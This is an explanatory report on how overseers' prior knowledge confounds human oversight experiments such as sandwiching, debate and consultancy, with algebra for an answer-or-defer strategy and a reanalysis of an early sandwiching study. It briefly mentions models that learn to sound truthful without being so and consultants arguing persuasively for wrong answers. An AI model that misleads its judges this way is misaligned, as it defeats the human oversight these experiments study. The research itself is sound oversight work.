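# Controlling for what overseers already know in human oversight experiments

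## What is a human oversight experiment, and when does an overseer have a knowledge advantage?

A human oversight experiment tests whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers come from an AI model that generally knows more about the subject than they do. Researchers choose a set of questions, have a model answer them, and give each participant some form of help, called a protocol, such as a conversation with the model or a transcript in which two copies of it argue. The participant (the *overseer*, or *judge*) then decides which answer is right. Researchers are looking for protocols that would still work on AI systems more capable than any human supervisor. Participants who already know the answers make that search harder. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports such experiments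 with 507 people, explains that accuracy after a debate may come from the debate or from what the judges already knew.

In 1939 Lewin, Lippitt and White compared groups of children under different styles of leadership. Suppose a participant in an oversight experiment has to answer a psychology exam question about which style got the most work out of the children: laissez-faire, democratic, authoritarian, or a mix of laissez-faire and democratic. The answer key has authoritarian, and she remembers this from a social psychology course. She reads the model's argument for democratic leadership and picks authoritarian anyway. The experimenters record a model error that an overseer caught. But she would have given the same answer without the model and under any other protocol, so her verdict gives no information about whether this protocol works.

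This question comes from an appendix to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun, et al., 2022), where the participant accepted the model's mistake. The participant sensibly presented answer choices to the model as separate true-or-false statements, each in a new conversation so that earlier replies could not influence later ones. The model rejected laissez-faire and then authoritarian, confidently explaining that involving people in decisions makes them productive. The participant chose democratic, which was wrong. Careful questioning did not reveal the error, but someone who remembered a lecture on the topic would have known the answer.

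### Why the test needs an answer key

These experiments belong to research on *scalable oversight*, a term whose meaning has changed. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it for a shortage of human time. Someone training an office-cleaning robot would like to score every attempt by how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long, so the trainer relies on quicker signals such as visible dirt, even though a human with enough time could judge the work well. Bowman and colleagues focused on ability instead, and defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. Both definitions are still used. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both, and reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab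 using scalable oversight protocols in production. Human oversight experiments are about the later definition, which makes them difficult to run.

Oversight protocols are meant for questions that nobody can answer without them, so nobody can check whether the overseer's verdict on those questions was right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. Its criteria for a good test question include a true answer available to the experimenters and a false answer plausible enough that the judge does not know the truth upfront. The paper noted that these two requirements conflict. If an answer key exists, somebody has worked out the answer, and usually somebody has also written it down in a textbook, practice exam or encyclopaedia that a participant may have read.

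### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed the best-known design for such tests in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*. The model's ability at the task falls between that of two groups of people, non-experts and experts. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge. The model has most of what the task requires but does not reliably use it. The experts have everything they need to judge the result.

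The usual example is medical advice, which Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra. A large language model has learned from more medical research than any one clinician, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get only the sound advice out of it. They may prompt the model, retrain it, or accept only what it repeats consistently. They may not ask a clinician or look anything up in the medical literature, because the rule against expert help also covers what experts have already written. Experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when the non-experts believe they have succeeded, to evaluate how far that is true. If the result is poor, the researchers revise the technique and start another cycle. They hope to end up with a technique that works on the first attempt, so that experts are no longer needed.

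The non-experts are not allowed to consult books because they stand in for humanity facing a model that knows more than any human, when there will be no book to consult. Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the design by replacing the experts with the answer key of an existing test, and later experiments have often done the same.

None of this accounts for books the participants have already read. The sandwich design ranks the people and the model by their overall performance on the task, and it requires only that the non-experts cannot do the task *reliably* on their own. They may still know many of the answers, including some the model gets wrong. An overseer has a *knowledge advantage* on a question when they know its answer and the model does not. The advantage is specific to one person and one question, so someone who scores far below the model overall can still have it on a question about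 a study she once wrote an essay on.

### Debate and the two kinds of consultancy

In *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a zero-sum game, so that each side gains by exposing the other's false claims. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treated as an empirical question.

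In *assigned consultancy*, a single model, the consultant, argues without an opponent for an answer the experimenters assign it, which is wrong half the time, while the judge questions it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate and as a worst-case version of training models on human ratings, a common practice that can teach a model to sound truthful without being so.

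In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. The name comes from a 2024 proposal that also trained the model to convince its evaluator. This report follows Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who kept the name but dropped the training in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Open consultancy is the harder baseline to beat, partly because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, a consultant can be artificially weak when it has to defend an answer it would not endorse. It is also close to ordinary life, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a situation structured like a consultancy.

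A consultant told to defend a wrong answer may well be able to give the right one, and a judge who rejects its case has recognized misleading advocacy. An open consultant chooses which answer to defend, so when it defends a wrong one, the model has made its own mistake. A knowledge advantage concerns this second kind of error, so "wrong" in the table below describes the answer the model would give if it were not assigned one.

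### Four cases, one of them informative

Every question falls into one of four cells, depending on what the overseer knows and whether the model is right. Each cell gives what a correct final verdict shows in that case.

| | Model's own answer is right | Model's own answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows the answer | Overseer and model agreed before anyone argued. The protocol had nothing to do. | The overseer has a knowledge advantage and could have corrected the model unaided. At most, the protocol did not talk them out of the truth. |
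| Overseer does not know the answer | The overseer accepted a right answer. Blind trust in the model gives the same verdict. | The overseer caught an error beyond their own knowledge, or made a lucky guess. |

In the top row, correct verdicts give almost no evidence that oversight worked, but incorrect ones can show that the protocol made an overseer's judgment worse. This would be the case if the psychology student knew the answer at the start but ended up picking democratic leadership. Researchers would want to detect this, so there is a reason to keep such people in an experiment, provided their correct verdicts do not count as successes of oversight.

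A participant who pressed "accept" on every question without reading would score perfectly in the bottom-left cell, so we cannot tell from a good score there whether an overseer weighed the argument. Accepting right answers still matters in practice, because a protocol that made people suspicious of everything would be useless.

In the remaining cell, the overseer does not know the answer and the model is wrong. Overseers cannot reach the right verdict there by remembering the answer or by deferring to the model, so if they are right more often than chance, something in the protocol must have helped them. When there are only two possible answers, though, an uninformed overseer who ignores the model and guesses at random will be right half the time, so a single correct verdict proves little and the researcher needs to compare the rate of correct verdicts with the guessing rate. An overseer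 who rejects whatever the model favours will also catch every error in this cell, but will reject every right answer in the cell to its left, so the two bottom cells need to be interpreted together.

An overseer can get three of the four cells right without evaluating any arguments, by answering from memory where they can and accepting the model's answer everywhere else. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggested that this *answer-or-defer strategy* explained some of the field's early success, and warned that human knowledge helps less as models improve. As models learn what people know, fewer questions fall in the top-right cell, where the overseer knows the answer and the model is wrong, and the experiment loses the accuracy it gained from them.

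The informative questions, those where the model argues for a wrong answer, also tend to be few. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues let Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro choose which side to argue, a setup called open consultancy. On text-only questions where judge and consultant had the same information, it chose correctly 84% of the time, leaving only 16% of those questions for studying its errors. The judges, which were language models standing in for people, scored high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong, so an average over all questions mostly reflects the cases where it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at spotting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Models have improved a great deal since, which leaves fewer errors to study on any fixed set of questions.

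### Knowing an answer and being able to check one

The informative cell can contain more than luck only if people can check answers they could not have found. This is possible in principle, as an example from Irving and colleagues shows. A novice at the board game Go cannot judge whether a champion program's move is good. But if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, the novice can count the score.

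The mathematical version of debate replaces the judge with a procedure *H* that must run in polynomial time, so it can do only a limited amount of work. *H* working alone answers a question *q* with *H(q)*, which covers only questions that are easy to compute. If a model may supply evidence *x*, the test becomes ∃*x*. *H(q, x)*, meaning that some *x* satisfies *H*. This covers the class NP, questions whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent may reply with *y*, the test becomes ∃*x*∀*y*. *H(q, x, y)*, meaning that some *x* satisfies *H* whatever the reply. Each further round lengthens the formula. If both sides play perfectly and the debate's length can grow polynomially with the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The range of questions grows because *H* gets more help, while its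 own computing limit stays the same.

For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about how many primes there are up to a million. Alice states the total and how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in two and states the counts again. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The protocol would have succeeded, because the judge reached the right verdict with some addition and one small test, without knowing how to count primes up to a million. If the judge had remembered that the total is 78,498, the same verdict would be no evidence that the protocol works.

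Few real questions are this easy to check, and Irving and colleagues offered the complexity results only as analogies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) goes further, arguing that no AI, however capable, is likely to solve the worst cases of such hard problems. A model's abilities probably come from regularities it learned from its data, and answers reached that way may not come with a certificate the judge can inspect. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current protocols also assume one person can correctly judge each small piece of a problem, but in research some pieces, such as how relevant an experiment is to a conclusion, remain hard enough that experts disagree about them.

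So checking an answer also takes some knowledge. Irving and Askell require that a test question involve facts the judge can recognise or look up, because a judge cannot settle a debate about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. Overseers in the bottom row of the table can therefore read a quotation, follow an inference and do arithmetic, but they don't know the answer. Not knowing the answer is a matter of degree, so a participant who half remembers the leadership study, or could work out the result in ten minutes, belongs somewhere between the two rows.

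Irving and Askell stress that skill as a judge is not the same as knowledge. They write that expertise often fails to carry over from one field to another, but the ability to evaluate arguments might. If it does, it is the ability to look for in overseers, because someone who judges arguments well could still be useful on a question that no human can answer, where remembered facts would not help. Because ability and knowledge are distinct, an overseer who is less able than the model may still have a knowledge advantage. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as their debater because it outranked their AI judges on standard benchmarks, and they recruited people without expertise in the topics. These choices could not rule out that a particular person had read about a topic, so they also asked every judge for an answer before the debate began.

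The judges' first answers also showed a difference between not knowing and being wrong. Some judges believed, for example, that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed, and so leaned towards false statements about how governments had regulated them. The design aimed for roughly half the judges to start with a mistaken belief of this kind. Before the debate, human judges choosing between two statements were right 41.3% of the time, which is below chance. An overseer with a mistaken belief belongs in the "does not know" row but is worse off than one with no opinion. They may reject a correct answer from the model, and if the model makes the same mistake they do, the agreement gives them no reason to check further. Recchia and colleagues add that people favour information that fits what they already believe, and that "the model is usually right" is also a prior belief.

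In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debate. Accuracy in an assigned consultancy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change well within chance. Debate was about nine points ahead on final scores, but the consultancy judges had started ten points higher, so the difference in how much the two groups changed is closer to nineteen points. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since the debate judges started with a low score. Either way, ignoring what judges believed beforehand would have made debate look less effective here, whereas ignoring it when overseers already know the answers makes a protocol look more effective.

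## How much success can come from answering what one knows and deferring on the rest?

Take an overseer who follows the answer-or-defer strategy to the letter and never reads an argument. Let *K* be the event that she knows the answer and *M* the event that the model's own answer is right. She is correct on everything she knows, and on the rest she is correct exactly when the model is, so the accuracy of the pair is

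*P(K) + P(not K and M)*

The model's accuracy on its own also splits into questions she knows and questions she doesn't:

*P(M) = P(K and M) + P(not K and M)*

On the questions she doesn't know, the pair's answer is simply the model's answer, so those questions cancel when we subtract the model's accuracy from the pair's:

*margin over the model = P(K) − P(K and M) = P(K and not M)*

The margin is the share of questions on which the overseer has a knowledge advantage. It does not depend on the protocol, so it would be the same whether she sat through a debate, questioned a consultant or looked at a blank screen.

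The pair usually outscores the overseer too. Working alone, she would have to guess on the questions she doesn't know, and deferring is better than guessing as long as the model does better than chance on them. So the pair can outscore both of its members without anyone examining an argument. Recchia and colleagues make this point about sandwiching experiments, where such a score looks like the result researchers hope for.

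### An example with 100 questions

Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each. The overseer knows 40 of the answers and the model gets 70 right. The numbers are invented, and they fall into the four cells like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer knows the answer | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Overseer does not know | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

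On her own, the overseer correctly answers the 40 questions she knows and about 15 of the other 60 by guessing among four options, for a score of 55. The model alone scores 70. Together they score 80, because the model gets 30 of her 40 right, she corrects the other 10, and she accepts the model's answers to the remaining 60, of which 40 are right. An experimenter might correctly report that the protocol added 10 points to the model's accuracy and 25 to the human's, but she accepted all 20 wrong answers that she could not have corrected from memory.

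Another overseer might know none of the answers but read a debate on each question, accept all 70 of the model's right answers and work out the correct answer to 10 of the 30 it got wrong. He would also score 80, so his headline accuracy would match hers even though his result is good evidence for debate and hers is no evidence at all.

The extra ten points in her case are still a real gain for anyone who just wants more right answers, and a separate line of research tries to produce such gains on purpose. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check facts, and found that combining the two sets of ratings according to the AI's confidence beat relying on either set alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) derive the same algebra as above for this purpose, and call the share of questions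 where the human is right and the AI wrong the "opportunity". In a test of oversight, this share is a nuisance because it consists of things people already know.

### Knowing that one knows

The derivation assumes that the overseer can tell which answers she knows. If she is only fairly sure, overriding the model can make the final answers worse. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this for yes-or-no questions. Each partner states a calibrated probability, meaning that of the answers to which a partner gives 80%, four in five are right. They proved that if a fixed rule for turning the two probabilities into a verdict never does worse than the weaker partner, whatever the questions are, it must always follow the same partner except where the other is completely certain. The answer-or-defer strategy is such a rule, because the overseer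 follows the model except where she is certain.

Being 95% sure isn't enough for that guarantee. Suppose the overseer is 95% sure of each of her answers to 20 questions and, as expected, gets 19 right. If the model has all 20 right, overriding it loses one correct answer and gains nothing. She can't tell from her own confidence, however well calibrated, whether she is in this situation, because that depends on how her errors compare with the model's.

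In general, the margin is the number of errors the overseer corrects minus the number of right answers she spoils. Suppose that in the 100-question example, she firmly believes a false answer to 12 of the 60 questions she doesn't know, and the model is right on 8 of those 12. If she overrides it on all 12, the pair's score drops from 80 to 72. She still knows the answers to ten questions the model gets wrong, but the margin is now two. A small margin is therefore poor evidence that overseers knew little.

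Shi and colleagues encountered this difficulty with real answers. They tried many rules for choosing between a human's and an AI's answer to the same question, mostly based on how confident each was. Even when they picked the best rule for each of 260 set-ups after seeing the test results, the combined answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the two sources. The gain that Jain and colleagues found evidently does not always occur. Participants in an oversight experiment may do better than these rules because they can draw on their own memory to distinguish facts they learned from hunches, but the formula gives the margin for someone who makes that distinction perfectly.

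### Estimating how much an overseer knows

An experimenter can't see the 40 in the table. What she can see is that overseers without help got 55 questions right, and some of those were lucky. If *k* is the share of answers an overseer knows and she guesses blindly at the others, her accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

*k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)*

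With four options, chance is 0.25, and (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, which recovers the 40 known answers.

Examiners have used the same correction for about a century, written as *R − W/(n − 1)*, where *R* is the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones and *n* the number of options. Here it gives 55 − 45/3 = 40 again. A blind guesser picks *n* − 1 wrong options for every right one on average, so the number of wrong answers can be used to estimate how many right ones were luck. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) reviews 21 ways of marking such exams and traces this one to 1924. It also reports the main complaint against such corrections, that they treat every examinee as either knowing an answer fully or guessing blindly, when most have some partial knowledge.

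Partial knowledge can make the estimate far too high. An overseer who knows only 10 of the 100 answers but can narrow each of the other 90 to two options gets 10 + 45 = 55 right. The corrected estimate is then 40 known answers, four times the true number.

If she answers only when she is certain, she can correct the model on at most ten questions. But she can also reject the model's answer whenever it is an option she has ruled out, and then choose between the two she has left. If the model is wrong on 30% of the questions she knows and 30% of those she has narrowed down, it makes 3 errors on the first group and 27 on the second. If those 27 errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, 18 of them fall on options she has ruled out, and she replaces half of these with the right answer. Her margin is 3 + 9 = 12 points, the same as an overseer with 40 fully known answers would get at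 that error rate, so the correction gives the right margin even though it misstates what she knows.

That agreement depends on the even spread, which seems unlikely in practice. A model's wrong answers are probably the tempting ones, which a half-informed person often won't have ruled out either. If all 27 errors are options she still considers possible, she corrects none of them and the margin falls to 3 points. So someone who scores 55% unaided can have a margin of 3 or 12 points without reading any argument, depending on which wrong answers the model gives.

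Mistaken beliefs make the correction err in the other direction. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were often misinformed and scored 41.3% before the debate. The correction would put the share of answers they knew at (0.413 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about −17%, which is impossible.

The same problem is harder to notice when unaided accuracy is at chance, because participants then seem to have known nothing. Someone who knows the answers to 30 of 100 two-option questions, firmly believes the wrong answer on another 30 and tosses a coin for the remaining 40 will score 50 on average. The correction treats her as knowing nothing, but she could correct any mistakes the model made on the 30 questions she knows.

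### What the two averages leave open

Suppose an experimenter knows that an overseer can answer 40 of 100 questions and that the model gets 70 right. These totals don't determine how much the overseer would gain over the model alone by answering what she knows and deferring to it on the rest. The gain depends on how many of the model's 30 errors fall on questions she knows.

The margin is at most the smaller of *P(K)*, the share of answers she knows, and *1 − P(M)*, the model's error rate. It is at least the larger of 0 and *P(K) − P(M)*. If her knowledge and the model's errors are statistically independent, the margin is *P(K) × (1 − P(M))*. All four rows below have the same averages.

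| How the knowledge overlaps | She knows, model right | She knows, model wrong | She doesn't know, model right | She doesn't know, model wrong | Pair's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gets right everything she knows | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| The example above | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Independent | 28 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 82 | 12 |
| As little overlap as possible | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 30 |

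The last row is alarming because an overseer who knows fewer than half the answers, paired with a model that gets nearly a third of the questions wrong, achieves a perfect score without any oversight taking place. In the top row, an identical overseer with an equally accurate model adds nothing. The averages narrow down the margin only when one of the limits is tight. With a model that is right 95% of the time, for example, the margin is at most five percentage points however much the overseer knows, so the effect fades as models improve.

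Data from Shi and colleagues suggest that estimates can be well off if they assume human and model errors are independent, a tempting default when nobody has measured the overlap. They collected human answers to 3,957 questions from eight datasets, on topics such as fact-checking, unsafe plans and deceptive chatbots, and took the most common answer among (usually) three raters. The human answers were right 62.5% of the time and those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Given these averages, the humans could have been right and the model wrong on anywhere from 0 to 34.7% of the questions. If the errors were independent, the share would have been 21.7%, but it was actually 12.7%.

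The missing nine points are the covariance between human and model errors, which is positive when the two tend to fail on the same questions. Pooling eight datasets should produce some of this covariance, since a dataset that is hard for people may also be hard for models. The 12.7% shows how much the overlap can change the result when the averages stay the same, but it doesn't measure knowledge advantage, because it includes lucky guesses and depends on a vote among raters. The overlap also varied by subject. Only the humans were right on a relatively large share of questions about deception, while often only the model was right on questions about bias and fairness.

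*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes an experiment on human-AI teams in which the AI's errors resembled the participants' errors more closely on one task than on the others, and the AI helped them less on that task. The paper warns that a person and an AI with comparable accuracy do not necessarily complement each other.

Replacing the human overseer with a weaker model also changes how much the overseer's knowledge overlaps with the overseen model's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human errors and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. If that holds more widely, a human judge is more likely than a model judge of similar accuracy to know something the overseen model doesn't. Differences in knowledge still matter when the overseer is a model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*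 (2025) studied strong models trained on weaker models' labels and found that much of the benefit depended on the two models knowing different things.

### Better on average, worse on some questions

In all four rows of the table, the model is more accurate than the unaided overseer, by 70 to 55, yet in three of them she knows answers that it gets wrong. The same happens between real models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. On 126 such graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 60.3% of the time and the older GPT-4o 39.7%, so the weaker model correctly answered 50 questions that the stronger one got wrong. Because Jiang and colleagues selected for disagreement, these figures don't measure how common such questions are in general.

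The theory in the same paper doesn't account for which questions each model or judge gets right. Jiang and colleagues give each model and each judge a single number for capability, assume that accuracy rises with it, and require the judge's number to be lower than that of at least one of the models (or of both, in a stronger version). The experiments also check this gap using overall accuracy, confirming that the judges' unaided accuracy, 11% to 26%, was below that of both models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also starts from one general score per model, based on the Elo ratings used in chess. It converts this into a separate score for each type of oversight task, which is more flexible, but each score is still an average over the whole task.

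An average gap is not enough to interpret an experiment, though it may be enough to prove theorems about average accuracy. Another part of the theory in Jiang and colleagues shows why. When two models defend different answers and the judge chooses one, the judge picks the right one with probability *q*, which is one half for a judge of zero capability and never falls as capability rises. A judge who knows the answer to a fifth of the disputed questions and tosses a coin on the rest has a *q* of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Another judge knows none of the answers but recognizes the wrong argument six times out of ten, so his *q* is also 0.6, and the theory does not distinguish between them. If new models both get that fifth of the questions right, those disputes disappear. On the remaining ones, the first judge's *q* falls to 0.5, while the second's can stay at 0.6 if the arguments have not become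 harder to judge.

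## Did prior knowledge explain the success of the first sandwiching experiment?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment. People who could question an unreliable chat model answered difficult questions far more accurately than either they or the model did alone. But an overseer can also beat both of those scores by answering the questions she knows and deferring to the model on the rest, so it matters how much of this success came from knowledge the participants already had.

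All the questions were multiple choice with four options. One task used MMLU, a large test with questions mostly from practice exams for school pupils, university students and professionals. The other used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts of around 5,000 words, mostly short stories. Reading one of these texts normally takes 15 to 30 minutes. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the model, which had the whole text, to find the relevant parts.

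The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained on human ratings to be helpful. The data-labelling company Surge AI hired ten people, five for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. They could ask the model anything, and they could reset the conversation to check whether it would give the same answer again. The people doing the reading task were warned in their instructions that they would get less than three quarters of the questions right if they just asked the model for the answers.

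Participants saw the correct answer after each question so that they could find out which ways of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues list this as a limitation because overseers of a more capable system would have no such feedback. Participants could also have used the feedback to learn when to trust their own memory over the model, which the answer-or-defer strategy requires. But they showed little sign of learning, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the aided questions.

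| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants alone, combined vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Participants with the model, combined vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the best-of-20 baseline, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a second model trained on human preferences picked the best attempt, and the first model used that attempt to answer. On MMLU, the prompt also contained five solved questions, which makes this baseline somewhat stronger than what non-experts could have achieved by themselves.

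Aided participants beat the directly questioned model by about 18 points on both tasks, but they beat the best-of-20 baseline by only about 10. So part of their success may have come from better prompting. One participant noted that the assistant could reach the right answer if the user took it through a calculation step by step. A user who does this gets a better answer but may not be able to tell when an answer is bad.

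### The excluded participants and the missing answers

The averages for participants cover four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task because they did so well without the model. The person excluded from MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The person excluded from QuALITY scored 89%, while the other four averaged 49%. Both beat the model's best result. The researchers could not entirely rule out cheating, but they concluded from their other dealings with the two that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

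Excluding this participant made sense because sandwiching requires people who lack something the model can provide, and this person outscored the model without its help. Corrected for guessing, their 84% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about 79% of the answers, so including them would have increased the influence of prior knowledge.

However, Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions create a selection effect, because the model is least likely to help very able participants. Without them, an experiment is less likely to show that assistance sometimes fails. The researchers also based the exclusions on unaided scores, which they collected after the aided round. And excluding a person for a high average doesn't control for the particular answers that the remaining four participants knew.

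Another problem is that participants answered different questions with and without the model. This kept them from reusing correct answers they had already been shown, but it also means that nobody recorded what a participant knew about the questions she answered with the model's help. The data therefore can't separate the errors she caught from the answers she already knew.

Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone on the full validation sets, so the three averages in any comparison come from three different samples of questions. Random sampling makes the averages comparable on average, but we can't tell from them which of the model's errors were on questions that participants could already answer.

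### What the averages predict

The published figures are still enough to estimate how an overseer who only answered or deferred would have scored. This report's own calculation combines the correction for guessing with the answer-or-defer formula, and assumes that what participants knew was statistically independent of what the model got right.

For MMLU, the correction gives

*k = (0.572 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.43*

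so participants knew about 43% of the answers. If they answered those correctly and accepted the model's answer to the other 57%, their accuracy would be

*0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756*

The predicted score is 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same steps give an estimate that participants already knew 31% of the answers and a predicted score of 72.0%, about five points below the observed 76.8%.

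Participants who knew 43% of the answers to a test like MMLU were well informed for non-experts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced MMLU, reports that workers without special expertise on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%. After the same correction, they knew about 13% of the answers. Effort may explain some of this gap, since the participants hired by Surge AI took the task seriously enough to send pages of comments, but those participants clearly had plenty of knowledge to contribute.

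The MMLU prediction is very close to the observed score, but this match alone does not prove that prior knowledge explained the experiment's success. Several of the numbers behind the match could easily have been different.

The most important factor is the overlap between what the participants knew and what the model got right. If the model was right on everything they knew, the pair would score 57.2%, the same as the model alone, while the smallest possible overlap would give 100%. Assuming independence gives a prediction between these two. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the share of questions that only the humans got right was about two fifths smaller than independence would have given. If the predicted gain over the model alone on MMLU shrank in the same proportion, the prediction would fall to 68%. Something else would then have to explain the remaining seven points or so, such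 as better prompting or participants catching errors by checking the model's claims.

The prediction also depends on how accurate the model is when a person defers to it. People who questioned it in several ways before accepting its answer may have got more accurate answers than the researchers got from a single direct question. Using the best-of-20 score changes the results as follows.

| Model accuracy used | MMLU predicted | MMLU observed | QuALITY predicted | QuALITY observed |
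|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 75.6 | 75.4 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
| Best of 20 attempts | 80.4 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |

Now the formula fits QuALITY almost exactly and overshoots on MMLU by five points. So a reasonable change to one input switches which task seems to support the answer-or-defer explanation.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) later also found that a model's accuracy alone failed to predict the accuracy of people using it, with significant differences in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The study collected answers to the same 396 MMLU questions from people alone, from two models alone and from people working with the models, including 7,336 conversations. Using the same questions for all three also removes the problem of comparing different samples.

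The 75.4% is also subject to sampling error. It comes from four people answering the same 100 questions, so its 95% margin of error is between four and eight points, depending on how often the four agreed. A match to within 0.2 points is therefore a coincidence, even if the explanation is correct.

The 31% is also hard to interpret for QuALITY because the formula describes an overseer who would have known the answer without the model's help. Few participants can have known the plots of these stories in advance, so their unaided score reflects what they could find by skimming the text for five minutes, along with any options they could rule out as implausible. With the model, they had the same five minutes for both skimming and chatting, so they may have found less by themselves.

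The calculation shows only that, on MMLU, an overseer with average knowledge for this group could have got the reported score without evaluating any arguments. The averages therefore aren't evidence that participants evaluated arguments well. One has to look at the conversations to find out what they did.

### What the conversations add

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues, along with data from a replication that used a stronger model. They counted how many messages the participant sent before answering each question. Someone who knows the answer doesn't need to consult the model, and someone who simply defers to it needs to ask only once. If participants followed the answer-or-defer strategy, short conversations should lead to correct answers at least as often as long ones. One might expect longer conversations to lead to correct answers more often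 if participants succeeded through careful questioning.

On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages before a correct answer and 5.60 before an incorrect one. The gap was wider in the replication, with 3.61 messages before a correct answer and 5.80 before an incorrect one. Each additional message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of answering correctly, and accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages. Participants who reset the conversation at least once, a technique several of them had recommended, were also less likely to answer correctly.

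On QuALITY, however, the original data averaged 4.53 messages before correct answers and 4.54 before incorrect ones, and the replication found no significant difference either. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the answer-or-defer strategy explains the difference between the tasks, because participants who had not read the story could not answer from what they already knew.

An obvious alternative explanation for the MMLU result is that hard questions lead people to have longer conversations and also make them more likely to be wrong. If so, long conversations don't cause the errors, and short ones need not reflect any particular strategy.

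Tests taken without any AI show a similar pattern. *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of children's test-taking, describes a robust finding that wrong answers take longer than right ones, and notes that this may be because wrong answers are more common on the hardest items. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, people took about 9.4 seconds on correct multiple-choice answers and 10.7 on wrong ones. Response times rose with difficulty, and on the hardest questions wrong answers were slightly faster than correct ones. These people had no model to defer to, so the association between effort and error can arise without deference. Thinking time is a different measure from the number of messages sent to a chatbot, but the same confusion of cause and effect is possible with either.

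A question's difficulty also depends partly on prior knowledge. An exam question on property law is easy for someone who has studied property law. Four participants answered each question, so comparing their answers to the *same* question would help. If those who sent few messages were right more often than those who sent many, the difficulty of the question could not explain it, though differences in their knowledge could. Recchia and colleagues instead pool all the conversations in their tests. They also treat 399 conversations as independent observations when only four people produced them, so one knowledgeable participant who rarely consulted the model could account for much of the pattern. The evidence for a difference in messages is therefore weaker than the p-value of 0.013 suggests. The replication produced a much smaller p-value, but pooling its conversations raises the same concern.

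Prior knowledge could explain how participants beat the model only if they knew answers that the model got wrong. Showing that they did best on questions they already knew would not establish this. The number of messages doesn't show which questions the model would have missed, so the reanalysis can't be used to measure how large the knowledge advantage was.

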